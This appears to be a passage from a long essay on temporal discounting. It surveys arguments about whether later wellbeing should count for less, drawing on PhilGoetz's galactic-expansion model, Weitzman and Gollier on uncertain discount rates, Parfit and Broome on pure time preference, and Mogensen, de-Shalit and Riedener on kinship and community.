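He deliberately makes assumptions that favour the future. In his model, a civilisation starts at the centre of the galaxy, where the stars are densest, and spreads outwards at the speed of light. It gets the most value physically possible from each star as soon as it arrives, and never uses a star up. He treats the galaxy as a flat disc, so the area within reach after t years grows as t². The galaxy has 100 billion stars, which thin out towards the edge, so the civilisation holds about 120t² − 0.0016t³ of them. He drops the negative term, which again favours the future. Yearly value is then proportional to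 t², and the agent discounts it at about 6.9% a year, which halves its weight every ten years.

Growth of this kind slows down in percentage terms. A quantity proportional to t² grows by about 2/t a year, which is 20% in year 10, 2% in year 100 and 0.2% in year 1,000. The discount rate stays at 6.9%. Discounted value therefore rises until about year 29, when the two rates are equal, and falls from then on. For a constant rate a, the share of the total that comes after year T is

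e^(−x) × (1 + x + x²/2), with x = a × T.

| Years from the start | Share still to come, halving every ten years | Share still to come, 0.1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 96.7% | over 99.99% |
| 100 | 3.1% | 99.98% |
| 500 | 6 in 10 trillion | 98.6% |
| 1,000 | 2 in 10^27 | 92.0% |
| 10,000 | 2 in 10^296 | 0.3% |

The first row contradicts the post. PhilGoetz gives 6,006 as the total and 5,805 as the value of the first ten years, and concludes that everything after the first decade makes up only 3.3% of the total. But 5,805 is the value of everything after the first decade, so he swapped the two shares. The commenter Dreaded_Anomaly found the mistake. PhilGoetz replied that with a halving time of ten years, about half of the value should come in the first ten. That would be true if yearly value were constant, but the civilisation starts with nothing and has few stars in its first decade, so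 it takes about 39 years to accumulate half of the total.

The correction delays PhilGoetz's conclusion by a few centuries at most. Almost none of the discounted value remains after 500 years. Even if space had another dimension, so that yearly value grew as t³, the share after 500 years would be only about 7 in a trillion. PhilGoetz also considers a civilisation whose minds run 100 times as fast as ours and discount 100 times as steeply per calendar year. He correctly calculates that all but 2 parts in 10^27 of its value comes in the first ten years.

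At a discount rate of 0.1%, growth outpaces the discount for 2,000 years, and more than 90% of the value comes after the first 1,000 years. Even so, 99.7% of the value comes within 10,000 years, when the civilisation has expanded only a fifth of the way to the galaxy's edge. An agent with this rate would care a great deal about the next few millennia but hardly at all about whether anyone settled the outer galaxy.

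### Replies to the argument from expansion

PhilGoetz infers his rate from returns on investment, which he says double an investor's money about every ten years. Another commenter, Steve Rayhawk, objected that investors could behave this way without caring less about later wellbeing. Someone who cares only about the people of the year 3000 would still choose $1 now over $1.05 next year if she could invest the dollar at 7%, because that would leave more for them. Her discounting is instrumental, meaning that she prefers money sooner because of what she can do with it in the meantime, and it lasts only as long as the returns do.

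If an economy depends on its stars, and their number grows by only 0.2% a year after a millennium, as in PhilGoetz's model, it can't keep paying investors 7% a year. He lets growth slow but keeps a discount rate that only continued growth would justify. This seems to me the most damaging objection, because it doesn't require any assumption he rejects.

The economist Robin Hanson has used compound returns to argue that people care very little about the distant future. *A Rational Altruist Punch in The Stomach* quotes his calculation that a 2% return multiplies an investment by a googol over 12,000 years, even after allowing for only a one-in-a-thousand chance that anyone receives it. He suggests that anyone who isn't eager to invest on these terms can hardly claim to care about people that far away. A reply to the post cites an estimate that 99% of institutions fail each century. At that rate,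 a fund would have a 10^-240 chance of lasting 12,000 years, far too small for the returns to compensate. Both calculations extend a rate from recorded history over a period longer than recorded history, so neither is much evidence of what people value.

Value might also keep growing exponentially. PhilGoetz credits Carl Shulman with suggesting that a loophole in physics could allow this, perhaps by giving access to other universes. If value grew at 2% a year forever and the agent discounted at 1%, each year would count for more than the last, and the far future would outweigh everything else. Even a one-in-a-million chance of such growth would be enough, because any single year more than about 1,400 years away would then have a higher expected discounted value than the present year. So an agent can't rely on a discount rate to stop the far future from dominating its decisions. One commenter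 accepted this but didn't want to care without limit about such possibilities. He thought discounting was a poor way to express limited concern, because he cared as much about happy strangers a billion years away as about those five years away.

Others took the result as a refutation of exponential discounting. The commenter Manfred pointed out that we don't want to ignore what happens in 50 years, and that much of our behaviour suggests we care about the far future. PhilGoetz answered that a feeling of concern is weak evidence about what someone values, and that only exponential discounting is consistent. The second claim is mistaken, as Rayhawk in effect told him, because any set of weights tied to calendar dates is consistent. PhilGoetz has a stronger point when he warns that an agent that cares about the far future might kill most people now alive to protect it. That is a reason to be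 careful about giving every year equal weight, but it doesn't show that later years matter less.

### When nobody knows the right rate

A constant rate also makes for strange comparisons between distant events. At 5%, a catastrophe 400 years from now counts for less than a hundredth of the same catastrophe 300 years from now. Weitzman (1998), in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, remarks that almost nobody feels this way. His solution keeps compound interest but treats the rate as unknown. His rate is the discount rate on goods, which depends on how productive capital will be centuries from now.

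Suppose the discount rate will be either 1% or 5% forever, with equal probability. A dollar's worth of goods in 100 years is worth 37 cents today in the first case and 0.8 cents in the second, so its expected value today is about 19 cents. The constant rate that gives the same expected value is about 1.7% over 100 years and 1.1% over 500 years. Using the average rate of 3% instead would give 5 cents for the goods in 100 years, and would undervalue the same goods in 500 years by a factor of about 9,000.

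The effective rate falls because the high-rate case soon contributes almost nothing to the average. After 100 years, the 1% case accounts for 98% of the expected value, and after 500 years practically all of it. Weitzman proves that with any number of possible long-run rates, the effective rate approaches the lowest of them. This holds even if the lowest rate is unlikely, although it then takes longer to dominate. If the 1% rate has only a one-in-a-hundred chance, the effective rate is still 4.6% over 100 years, but it falls to 1.9% over 500.

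All this depends on the uncertainty being persistent. If a new coin toss each year set the rate at 1% or 5%, high and low years would largely cancel out, and the effective rate would stay near 3% forever. Weitzman expects his result to hold roughly for centuries, but not millennia, if rates drift back to an average very slowly. *Discounting the Distant Future* (2000) looks for persistence in two centuries of American interest rates. A model in which rates wander without returning to any average fits the record about as well as one in which they eventually return, so we can't tell from the record how long the effective rate would keep falling.

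### Averaging present values or future values

Gollier (2003), in *Maximizing the expected net future value as an alternative strategy*, reached the opposite conclusion by a method that seems equally reasonable. He compared investments by their expected value at the future date rather than their value today. In his example, a project returns a guaranteed 1% a year for 200 years, while experts are evenly split on whether the market will return 5% a year or nothing. A dollar would grow to about $7 in the project, but in the market it would become either $17,000 or $1, an average of about $8,600. Gollier's rule therefore rejects the project.

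Under Weitzman's rule, a project that costs $1 today and pays $7 in 200 years is worth doing. The $7 is worth $7 today if the market returns nothing, and almost nothing if the market returns 5% a year. The average of these two values is more than $3.50, which exceeds the project's cost.

The same difference appears with rates of 1% and 5%:

| Years ahead | Effective rate, averaging present values | Effective rate, averaging future values |
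|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.8% | 3.2% |
| 100 | 1.7% | 4.3% |
| 500 | 1.1% | 4.9% |

Gollier wrote that "we are both wrong", because both rules leave out what people want. He traced the disagreement to who bears the risk. If people today invest a fixed sum, their descendants bear it, because the amount they receive depends on the return. People today bear it if they instead guarantee their descendants a fixed sum, since the return then determines how much they have to put aside.

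Gollier and Weitzman settled the matter together in *How Should the Distant Future be Discounted When Discount Rates are Uncertain?* (2009). They assume that people learn the true rate just after deciding on the project and then divide their consumption between dates as well as they can. If the rate turns out to be r, people save until an extra unit of consumption now is worth as much to them as the e^(rt) units it would become by date t. The project is worthwhile if its expected benefit, measured by what an extra unit is worth to people at date t, is at least its expected cost, measured by what an extra unit is worth to them now.

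Because of how people save, we can write that comparison entirely in terms of the present or entirely in terms of date t. The first version gives Weitzman's formula and the second gives Gollier's, except that the probability of each possible rate is adjusted for how much an extra unit is worth to people if that rate is correct. With this adjustment, both formulas give the same effective rate, which declines towards the lowest possible value.

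If wellbeing depends on the logarithm of consumption in the 1%-or-5% case, people consume the same amount now whichever rate is true, so Weitzman's original formula needs no adjustment and gives 1.7% over a century. Gollier's formula needs a large adjustment because it treats a future dollar as equally valuable to people in both cases. After 100 years at 5%, people are nearly 50 times as rich as after 100 years at 1%, so an extra dollar does them about a fiftieth as much good. The adjusted probabilities are 98% for the 1% case and 2% for the 5% case, instead of half each. The average future value of a dollar then falls from $67 to $5.30, which is also a return of 1.7% a year.

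According to Greaves, economists have since widely agreed that something like Weitzman's original conclusion is right, but they still differ over why and under exactly what conditions. She adds that a planner who uses a declining rate may later want to reverse earlier decisions, like other agents who don't discount at a constant rate.

Even if Weitzman is right, very little of the far future survives when the lowest possible rate is above zero. With 1% and 5% equally likely, a benefit 10,000 years away gets half the weight it would have at 1%, or about 3 × 10^-44. The weight is far higher if the right rate might be zero. An agent who thinks there is a 10% chance that wellbeing should count equally at all times, and who averages the discount factors, gives every date a weight of at least 0.1. *Additive Damages, Fat-Tailed Climate Dynamics, and Discounting* shows that if the rate of pure time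 preference might be arbitrarily close to zero, the expected discounted harm from climate change can grow without limit. In a simpler case, at a discount rate of δ, a harm that recurs every year forever has a discounted total of roughly 1/δ times one year's harm. If every rate between 0 and 1% is equally likely, the average of 1/δ is infinite.

Averaging over views about pure time preference is harder to justify than averaging over returns. According to Greaves, Weitzman's 1998 argument is general enough to cover both, but she knows of no detailed attempt in the discounting literature to apply expected-value reasoning to pure time preference. One difficulty is that the average of 0.1 depends on giving the present a weight of 1 on every view. Someone could equally well give that weight to a time 10,000 years from now. The present would then have a weight of 1 on the view that all times count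 equally, but about 10^43 on the view that the rate is 1%, and the average would overwhelmingly favour the present. Gollier and Weitzman could rule out this reversal for money because people adjust their saving to the true return, but people who disagree about how much later wellbeing matters have no similar adjustment to appeal to.

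## Does wellbeing matter less because it comes later?

Most philosophers who write about discounting think δ, the rate of pure time preference, should be zero, and so do many economists. Frank Ramsey used a positive rate in some of his calculations in 1928, but he called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" and blamed it on weak imagination. The economist Arthur Pigou thought people see future pleasures on a reduced scale because "our telescopic faculty is defective".

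Their main reason, often called the arbitrariness argument, is that a date alone can't make anything better or worse. Suppose one person has a migraine in 2030 and another has one in 2130. Both migraines last a day and hurt equally, and the two people's lives are otherwise alike. Anyone who thinks the later migraine is less bad can only point to its date as the reason. The year 2130 may differ from 2030 in ways that matter, such as having better painkillers, but we can count those differences directly.

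In *Energy Policy and the Further Future* (1983), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared time with space. The people we owe the most tend to live near us, yet nobody proposes to discount the effects of our actions by a percentage for each yard of distance. At 1% a yard, an injury a mile away would count for about a forty-millionth as much as the same injury here.

In *Caring about the Distant Future*, the economist Tyler Cowen (2007) repeats an example that he and Parfit published in 1992. In it, you have just turned 21 and learn that you will soon die of cancer because Cleopatra once wanted an extra helping of dessert. If people in her time had discounted wellbeing at only 1% a year, the 60 years of life you lose would have counted for less than three seconds of theirs.

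Cowen also imagines astronauts who travel at nearly the speed of light and return, hardly older, after millions of years have passed on Earth. At a discount rate of 1% a year, a safe landing a million years from now gets a weight of about 10^-4321, so it would hardly be worth giving them the fuel. One could instead discount by the time that passes for the crew, but that would mean giving up the idea that the date on Earth matters.

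Greaves reports another of Cowen's arguments, which uses the Pareto principle that an outcome is better if it is better for somebody and worse for nobody. Suppose Sarah's life would contain 50 units of wellbeing if she lived now and 60 if she lived a century later, and nobody else would be affected. Discounted at 1% a year, the later life counts for only 22 units, so the discounted total is higher for the outcome that is worse for Sarah and no better for anyone else. Keeping δ above zero therefore means giving up the Pareto principle in cases like this.

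Ramsey's own feelings were less impartial than his economics. In a 1925 talk to a Cambridge discussion society, he said that his picture of the world was drawn in perspective and not like a model to scale, with human beings in the foreground and the stars as small as threepenny bits. He applied the same perspective to time. The world would eventually cool and everything would die, but that was so far off that its present value at compound discount was almost nothing. This need not contradict his economics of 1928, because the talk was about what he cared about, while the economics was about how a society should add up people's enjoyments.

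### Parfit's six arguments

Parfit considers six arguments for a social discount rate, which gives less weight to the later effects of public policy. The arguments are that voters care less about the future, that predictions about it are less reliable, that resources could earn a return elsewhere, that later people will be richer, that people today would otherwise have to sacrifice too much, and that we owe more to our children than to remote descendants. He thinks the first is irrelevant and answers the other five in much the same way. Each of these five appeals to something that may matter morally but doesn't vary exactly with time, so he thinks we should count that factor directly instead of discounting for time.

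One argument for discounting the future appeals to democracy. The economist Stephen Marglin wrote in 1963 that he considered it "axiomatic" that a democratic government reflects only the preferences of people now alive. On this view, if they discount the future, the government should too. Parfit replies that this confuses whether a community is justified in caring less about the later effects of its policies with whether its government should overrule it if it does. If a majority wanted to wage an aggressive war and cared nothing about the foreigners it would kill, someone could think that the government must obey the majority without thinking that the majority is right.

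Marglin could accept all this, since he was describing a government's job. Pigou, by contrast, thought the state should act as trustee for the unborn. In *Discounting the Future*, Broome (1994) doesn't take sides, because he is asking which policies would have the best results, and a government might have a duty to do something else. His approach seems right, since voters' impatience may limit what a government is entitled to do about nuclear waste without making the waste any less harmful.

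Broome also questions how well present preferences can represent everyone affected. He imagines a trust that borrows against the earnings of future generations and buys resources on their behalf. While it is buying, future goods become more expensive and interest rates fall. Rates return to about where they were once the economy settles, but by then a large amount of resources has passed from us to our successors. We have our present share only because they can't bid for it. Cowen points out that how much the trust can borrow depends on the interest rate used to value future earnings, ranging from almost nothing at a high rate to an immense amount at a low one. The thought experiment is therefore a good reason to distrust existing rates, but it doesn't show which rate to use instead.

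### Returns on investment and richer successors

The argument from returns is that money is worth more the sooner it arrives, because someone can invest it in the meantime. Parfit agrees, but points out that many benefits can't be invested. If a government builds an airport over a beautiful stretch of countryside, people lose the enjoyment of it every year afterward. They couldn't have invested that enjoyment to earn interest, so returns on investment are no reason to give less weight to enjoyment in later years.

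His answer to the argument from wealth is similar. An extra pound usually does less good to a rich person than to a poor one, and perhaps we should also care less about benefits to people who are already well off. But both are reasons to give less weight to benefits to the rich, whenever they live. Some of our successors may be no richer than we are, and neither reason would apply to them.

Suppose that money invested today will quadruple in 50 years, a return of about 2.8% a year. Suppose also that people will then be four times as rich, and that an extra pound will do them a quarter as much good. A pound in 50 years is therefore worth 25p now. We can get this figure either from the return, because 25p invested today becomes a pound, or from the recipients' greater wealth, but applying both discounts to get 6p would be a mistake.

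Suppose that waste from a factory will cause a child to be born with a deformity, either this year or in 50 years, and that £100,000 would fully compensate a child born this year. Parfit grants that the later child would be cheaper to compensate, because £25,000 set aside today would grow to £100,000 in 50 years. Broome thinks he shouldn't have granted this, because money will do only a quarter as much good by then. The later child will need £400,000, so we have to set aside £100,000 today, the same as for a child born now. The return on the money and the fall in its usefulness cancel out, leaving only the harm to the child, which is the same in both cases. An analyst who discounted the deformity itself at 2.8% would value preventing it at only £25,000. Parfit adds that the cost of compensation is irrelevant if nobody is going to pay it.

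But Broome defends discounting for ordinary goods. Without it, an analyst would have to trace how using a tonne of concrete this year instead of next affects everyone's wellbeing at every later date. Prices already contain much of that information. Broome also sees nothing misleading in calling this a discount for time, even if it exists because people will have more goods later. Phone companies used to charge less for evening calls because fewer people were using the lines, and customers still called it an evening discount.

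But the market doesn't discount everything at the same rate. If $100 buys 20 bottles of wine today, or 21 next year after a year in the bank, wine's own interest rate is 5%. Most manufactured goods have fairly similar rates, because technology can turn this year's goods into a larger quantity next year. It can't do that with an unspoilt valley, so the valley's own rate is about zero. Broome concludes that the market method, properly applied, leads to Parfit's conclusion about the airport. Analysts go wrong by averaging the rates of many goods and applying the average to everything.

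Saving lives is a more puzzling case, because health services can save more people later by investing now. Suppose a service could save 100 people this year or 103 next year, and that each life counts equally. It should wait, but next year it will face the same choice, and if it always waits it will never save anyone. Broome suggests that waiting eventually stops being better, because societies tend to start by saving the people with most to gain, such as a 20-year-old with a long life ahead. As they save more people, they reach patients with less to gain, such as a 90-year-old. At some point the extra people saved by waiting would gain so little that it is better to act now. Lifesaving should then be discounted, but only because each life saved later adds less wellbeing on average. We can't use market prices to work out when we have reached that point, so someone has to judge it directly.

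A project can also be worth doing even if other investments would return more. Greaves separates two questions that a government might ask about a sea wall: whether building it is better than spending the money on consumption today, and whether investing in something more productive would be better still. The answer to both may be yes. The government can use the returns on other investments to decide which one to choose, but those returns don't determine how much the wellbeing of the people behind the wall matters.

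### Can markets reveal the right δ?

Some economists nevertheless think δ should be based on how people behave. Greaves and others describe this as a disagreement about how to choose the numbers in Ramsey's formula, r = δ + ηg. Stern chose a δ near zero on ethical grounds, while Nordhaus chose his parameters to fit observed interest rates.

To infer δ, one assumes that people have invested up to the point at which the return on a little more investment equals δ + ηg. Suppose the return is 5% and consumption grows by 2% a year. There are still two unknowns:

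| Assumed η | δ that fits the same market data |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3% |
| 1.5 | 2% |
| 2 | 1% |
| 2.5 | 0% |

So the interest rate alone can't rule out a δ of zero, and evidence about η doesn't settle the matter either. According to Greaves, Gollier inferred values of η between 2 and 4 from people's insurance choices, and British tax figures from the late 1990s imply values of 1.3 to 1.4. With a 5% return and 2% growth, these values would put δ between −3% and 2.4%.

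A positive interest rate also may not show whether people care less about their later wellbeing. Broome attributes the rate mainly to technology. If timber left standing grows by 5% a year, landowners will hold back their trees until next year's timber costs about 5% less than this year's, and buyers then adjust their plans to the prices. Buyers may value later goods less because they expect to have more of them, or because they care less about their own later wellbeing, which Broome calls imprudence. Either explanation fits a positive interest rate, and he knew of no convincing evidence about how common imprudence is.

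Economists who rely on observed behaviour reply that it is undemocratic for philosophers to impose their own δ. But observed behaviour could at best tell us what values a nation holds. Kelleher makes this point in *Temporal Discounting and Climate Change* (2024) about studies that infer δ and η from the investments of elected governments. Kelleher adds that the priorities of real societies may be relevant to policy without making ethics irrelevant.

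### How good an outcome is, and how much to care about it

Kelleher argues that the two camps often mean different things by what looks like the same formula. Philosophers usually assume that the discounted sum ranks outcomes from best to worst. If it does, a positive δ means later wellbeing adds less to how good an outcome is, and the arbitrariness argument applies directly.

Economists in another branch of the field use a sum of the same form for a different purpose. They assume that people care about their descendants, but less with each generation, and that this care shrinks at a constant rate, which Kelleher calls θ (theta) to distinguish it from δ. They then look for arrangements in which nobody's preferences could be better satisfied without satisfying someone else's less. Under certain assumptions, every such arrangement maximises a discounted sum with θ in place of δ. The sum picks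 out one efficient arrangement among many, and θ describes how quickly people's concern shrinks, without implying that their grandchildren's lives are worth less.

Kelleher thinks Nordhaus may be using the formula in this second way. If so, the philosophers' criticism that he undervalues future people doesn't apply. They could ask instead why climate policy should aim at the arrangement that would emerge if people today had the right to pollute as much as they liked and later generations could pay them to stop. According to Kelleher, Nordhaus never really defends that aim. He also leaves out the transfers of wealth between generations needed to reach it.

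We still can't infer how much people *should* care about later wellbeing from how much they do. Kenneth Arrow defended a positive δ by arguing that morality lets people favour those close to them. Several critics, including Cowen and Parfit, replied that we can count later wellbeing as equally valuable without being obliged to maximise the total. Greaves suggests Arrow's side could answer that their formula may be meant to find the most advisable action for a particular agent, within the limits of morality, rather than to measure overall value. A doctor deciding what she should do can treat her son's broken arm before a stranger's identical one and still agree that the two injuries are equally bad.

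If the question is how good an outcome is, the arbitrariness argument and the case of Sarah remain strong. The argument from democracy fails, and the arguments from returns and wealth support discounting only goods. If the question is how much concern an agent should have, democracy becomes relevant, because a government's duties may depend on whom it represents. The arbitrariness argument also loses some of its force, because a relation such as being someone's son, unlike a date, can be a reason for extra care. But anyone who defends δ on these grounds must say which relation justifies it and why that relation should weaken by the same percentage every year. Ramsey's perspective describes his own concern well enough, but it doesn't provide such a reason.

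### Preferring one's own pleasures sooner

A preference for earlier pleasures seems more innocent within a single life. *Rationality and Time Bias* (Podgorski, 2025) describes booking a worse seat for a film's first night when a better one would be available a week later. Philosophers call such a preference near bias when it concerns timing alone and not, say, the risk that the cinema will close. The nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick thought it unreasonable because a difference in time alone is no reason to care more about one moment of consciousness than another.

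Podgorski tests this reasoning on an odder preference. Garfield would rather have a painful operation on a Tuesday without anaesthetic than on a Monday with it, although Mondays feel no different to him. His preference looks irrational, but this is hard to prove without assuming that rational people need reasons for their basic preferences. Followers of David Hume deny this and ask only that preferences be coherent, which Garfield's are. On some views, getting what one wants is itself part of wellbeing, so a Tuesday operation is better for him in one respect. Someone with near bias can give the same replies. Podgorski argues that appealing to self-interest doesn't help much, because rational people can care about other things as well, and one would need a separate argument against caring about timing.

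Near bias that applies only to the future can lead people to make choices they could have predicted they would regret. Greaves imagines a man called Ben who enjoys every doughnut equally but discounts his future enjoyment by 60% a day. On Monday he chooses one doughnut on Tuesday over two on Wednesday. By Wednesday neither day is in the future, so he discounts neither and regrets his choice. Greaves considers this less serious than a reversal like the trustees', because Ben never tries to undo a plan halfway through.

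Some philosophers defend near bias by arguing, as Parfit did, that it can be rational to care less about a future self who shares fewer of one's memories, intentions and values. But these connections don't fade at a steady rate, and they can return, as when a temporary illness passes. Podgorski also doubts that weaker connections make pain less important. He imagines that Jekyll needs a painful operation and also has to take a pill that will suppress his memories and alter his personality for a day. The operation will last one hour if he has it before the pill takes effect, and two hours if he has it during that day. It seems clear that he should choose the shorter operation, even though the person who would otherwise suffer for two hours would have little connection with him as he is now. If that's right, the defence may explain why someone cares less about a later self's projects, but not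 why later pain should count for less.

### From one life to many

Even if near bias is permissible within one life, it doesn't follow that we may apply it to other people's lives. Someone who chooses a smaller pleasure today over a larger one later bears the loss themselves, but when a generation does this, other people bear it. Cowen adds that impatience makes sense only for a person who has to wait. Our great-great-grandchildren "are not sitting around, waiting impatiently", and medieval peasants gained nothing by being born before us.

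Near bias also seems to depend on how long the wait feels. Someone who would rather have a small treat now than a larger one tomorrow might stop caring about the delay if they were about to be under anaesthetic until then. Likewise, people don't experience the centuries before their birth, and we won't experience the centuries after our deaths. In experiments, near bias shrinks or disappears when people choose for someone else, and it is weaker for events that nobody experiences as pleasant or painful.

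Our bias toward the near future may not disappear entirely when we think about other people. Sung (2023) argues in *Time Bias and Altruism* that we are typically more concerned with other people's near future than with their distant future, just as we are with our own. A parent might worry more about a daughter's exam next month than about her pension. But the parent and daughter are both already alive and waiting, unlike people who will be born in 2300.

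When people care less about those born later, the reason may be that future people seem like strangers. Social discounting means giving less weight to a benefit because it goes to someone who feels less close. In *Social discounting outpredicts temporal discounting in intergenerational judgment*, a preregistered study with 5,801 participants, Law, Amormino and colleagues found that judgments about future generations tracked people's social discounting more closely than their discounting of time. This is evidence about what drives those judgments and doesn't justify them, but it suggests that anyone defending them has to defend giving less weight to people who feel less close. A stranger alive today and a stranger born in 2300 may feel equally remote, and someone whose concern depends only on closeness would then have no reason to favour the one who lives earlier.

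## Do kinship and shared life justify caring more about nearer generations?

Kinship is the most obvious relation that could justify caring more about people who live sooner, since our children will mostly live before our grandchildren. Philosophers call a reason agent-relative if it depends on who the agent is, like a doctor's reason to treat her own son first, and agent-neutral if it applies to everyone alike.

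The philosopher Simon Caney rejects pure time preference because a person's place in time can't affect their moral status. In *‘The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿’?*, a 2019 working paper, Andreas Mogensen replies that we can favor nearer generations without assuming that it does. He cares more about his wife than about anyone else, without thinking that she has a higher moral status or that the rest of us should put her first. We might likewise care more about the next generation than about later ones while agreeing that all their lives are equally valuable. The title comes from Nicholas Stern, who set δ, the rate of pure time preference, close to zero but thought this argument for a higher rate had "some traction".

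### Discounting for kinship

Mogensen starts from the common-sense view that parents may strongly favour their own children, and perhaps ought to. They may also favour their grandchildren, but less strongly, and each later generation less still as the tie weakens. The same applies to people without children and their nephews and nieces. He calls this decline in favouritism "discounting for kinship". By kinship he means whatever feature of family relationships justifies favouritism, biological or not.

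He admits that on this view distance in the family tree matters, not distance in time. A family whose members have children at 20 produces six generations in 120 years, but one whose members have children at 40 produces only three. Riedener, in *Authenticity, Meaning and Alienation*, imagines the whole universe freezing at midnight for a thousand years and then carrying on without anyone noticing. You would have no less reason to buy your partner a present for a birthday after the freeze. Discounting for kinship wouldn't reduce the birthday's weight either, because no new generation arrives during the freeze. A yearly discount rate can therefore only approximate discounting for kinship.

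Suppose a woman's concern for each descendant halves with every 30-year generation, a fall of about 2.3% a year. Suppose also that every couple has two children. The population then stays the same size, but her own descendants double with each generation:

| Generation | Years from now | Weight of each descendant | Number of descendants | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 30 | 1/2 | 2 | 1 |
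| Grandchildren | 60 | 1/4 | 4 | 1 |
| Fifth | 150 | 1/32 | 32 | 1 |
| Tenth | 300 | 1/1,024 | 1,024 | 1 |

Suppose a woman's concern for each descendant halves with every generation, while the number of descendants doubles. She hardly cares about any one person in the tenth generation, but she cares as much about that generation as a whole as about her children. If her line lasts 10,000 years and keeps doubling, her children receive only 0.3% of her total concern. The doubling can't last that long, because by the 33rd generation she would have more descendants than there are people alive today, and her family lines would merge long before then. If each descendant instead had only one child, her concern for each generation as a whole would halve every time, and all her descendants together would count for no more than she does herself. So how much the far future matters depends on how fast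 descendants multiply as well as how fast concern for each person fades.

Parfit thought a discount for kinship should level off. He allowed that we should perhaps care more about our children than our grandchildren, but he doubted that we should care more about the fifteenth generation than the sixteenth. Mogensen agrees, because kinship adds to the basic concern we owe to everyone, and that concern remains even when kinship no longer adds anything. On this view, we should never care less about a distant descendant than about a stranger alive today.

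He can use this to check proposed discount rates. At 1.5% a year, a person living 500 years from now counts for 1/1,710 as much as one of us. To accept that on grounds of kinship, we would have to favour one of our own over 1,710 strangers alive now, which he thinks requires "an excessive degree of clan loyalty". He suggests that the weight should never fall below 1/500. The woman in the example would reach that level after about nine generations, or 270 years. Lloyd (2021), in *Time discounting, consistency and special obligations*, also thinks the weights must level off above zero, although he defends discounting for nearness in time itself.

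Weights that level off don't decline exponentially, so each generation can expect its successors to reverse some of its plans. Mogensen doesn't consider this irrational, because successive generations are different people with different children to favour.

### From parents to the world community

Most of the next generation will be strangers to any one of us. Kinship gives a Norwegian no reason to care more about an unrelated Bangladeshi alive today than about one born in 2150. Mogensen points out that this matters for climate policy, because the worst harm will fall on poor countries. Citizens of a rich country may have to choose between cutting emissions, which helps people in poor countries later, and paying for clinics and clean water there now. If they are equally unrelated to both groups, the right δ for that choice is zero. Kinship also wouldn't give a whole society a single discount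 rate, since each person has different descendants.

His solution is to ask what today's world community should do together. Everyone born later will descend from someone alive now, so from this standpoint no future person is a stranger, and the next generation is related to the present one as children are to their parents.

To show that a group can have reasons that none of its members has, he imagines two mothers, Hiroko and Nadezhda, and three people drowning: Hiroko's son, Nadezhda's daughter and a stranger to them all. Neither mother can save anyone alone, but together they can save two of the three. Hiroko has no reason to prefer saving both children to saving her son and the stranger, and the same is true of Nadezhda and her daughter. Yet it seems clear that together they should save the two children.

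Mogensen leaves open who belongs to the world community and whether billions of people with no shared way of making decisions can have reasons as a group. He also concedes that a group can't simply take over a parent's reasons, because a group that includes a boy's parents is not his parent.

The simplest explanation of the drowning case is that the mothers' separate ties add up. But if ties add up, the present generation's combined tie to each future person may not weaken over the generations. A child has two parents, a grandchild has four grandparents, and someone in the tenth generation has 1,024 lines of descent from people alive now. If each tie halves with every generation, the total for each future person stays the same. To get a discount, Mogensen needs either individual ties that weaken by more than half each generation or a separate tie between whole generations, and he doesn't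 explain what a tie between generations would consist in.

### Belonging to the same community

Avner de-Shalit, in *Why Posterity Matters*, bases our obligations to future generations on shared community instead of descent. He assumes that people's communities are part of who they are, and that belonging to one brings obligations to its other members. He argues that a community can extend through time. Christians baptise their children as earlier Christians did, parliaments open with old ceremonies, and nations honour soldiers who died before most of today's citizens were born. People who do these things already see themselves as members of a community that spans generations.

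Other philosophers have doubted that such a community can include people not yet born. Norman Care argued that we can't form bonds with people who can never reciprocate, and Martin Golding argued that we can't expect to share a common life with them. De-Shalit's examples only partly answer these objections, because nearly all the examples concern our ties to the past. We know what earlier members of our communities valued, but we can only guess whether people in 2300 will want to continue our traditions. De-Shalit also insists that members must be free to criticise their community's values or leave it, so the bond may end whenever later generations do either.

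De-Shalit concludes that our positive obligations, such as supplying people with resources, "fade away" for very remote generations. He had argued earlier, in *Community and the Rights of Future Generations* (1992), that rights to welfare make sense only within a community that provides for its members. But communities change at an uneven pace, and a revolution may break more ties in ten years than the previous two centuries did. A Polish Catholic today may also have more in common with one in 2100 than with a living Japanese Buddhist, and de-Shalit's argument would then imply stronger obligations to the later person.

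### Authenticity and meaning

Riedener thinks arguments of this kind can't reduce our concern for the far future enough. Kinship, friendship and gratitude may give us reason to favour some people over strangers, but we should still care a great deal about strangers, and the far future may contain an enormous number of them. He therefore looks for reasons to care less about people in the far future than about strangers alive today.

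He assumes that a good life consists at least partly of things like friendship, achievement and virtue, which are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. He also assumes that life in a hundred thousand or a million years will be radically different from ours in ways we can't foresee.

Riedener's argument from authenticity begins with Leah, who teaches Zen although meditation bores her and she doesn't really understand or believe the philosophy. She seems to be living inauthentically, because she promotes something whose value she doesn't appreciate. In his view, appreciating a value means responding to it with the right feelings and understanding what makes it valuable. We can do this for most of what makes our contemporaries' lives good, but not for the goods of the far future. People then might enjoy "schmusic", performances in which magnets move around an audience that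 can sense magnetic fields. Because we don't know which such goods will exist, we can only promote future wellbeing in the abstract. Riedener compares this to praising a book without knowing whether it is a book.

Riedener's argument from meaning compares Egan, a sperm donor, with Djamila, who uses his donation and raises their daughter alone. The daughter's life goes very well. Egan claims that this gives his life as much meaning as it gives Djamila's, but he seems to be wrong. Riedener explains this by arguing that the good we do makes our lives meaningful to the extent that it expresses our own character, talents and values. The daughter's friendships and love of music owe a great deal to Djamila's care, but from Egan's point of view they are mostly accidental. Our influence on people a million years from now would be even more accidental, because countless other causes will intervene.

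If Riedener is right, we have stronger reasons to help contemporaries, meaning anyone living within the next few hundred years or so. His argument therefore doesn't support favouring people in 2030 over people in 2130. He is arguing against a demanding form of strong longtermism, on which we should almost always do whatever is best for the very long term and treat everything else as a tie-breaker. He accepts that the far future may be one of our main moral priorities and that we should probably spend much more on it than we do.

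### Harming strangers

A mother may pay for her daughter's piano lessons instead of giving the money to charity, but she may not steal a stranger's savings to pay for them. Parfit applies this distinction to governments. The United States may usually put its own citizens first, but if fallout from a nuclear test will kill several people, it may not move the test to the Indian Ocean so that the victims are foreigners. He suggests that closer ties do not excuse grave harms to our remote successors either.

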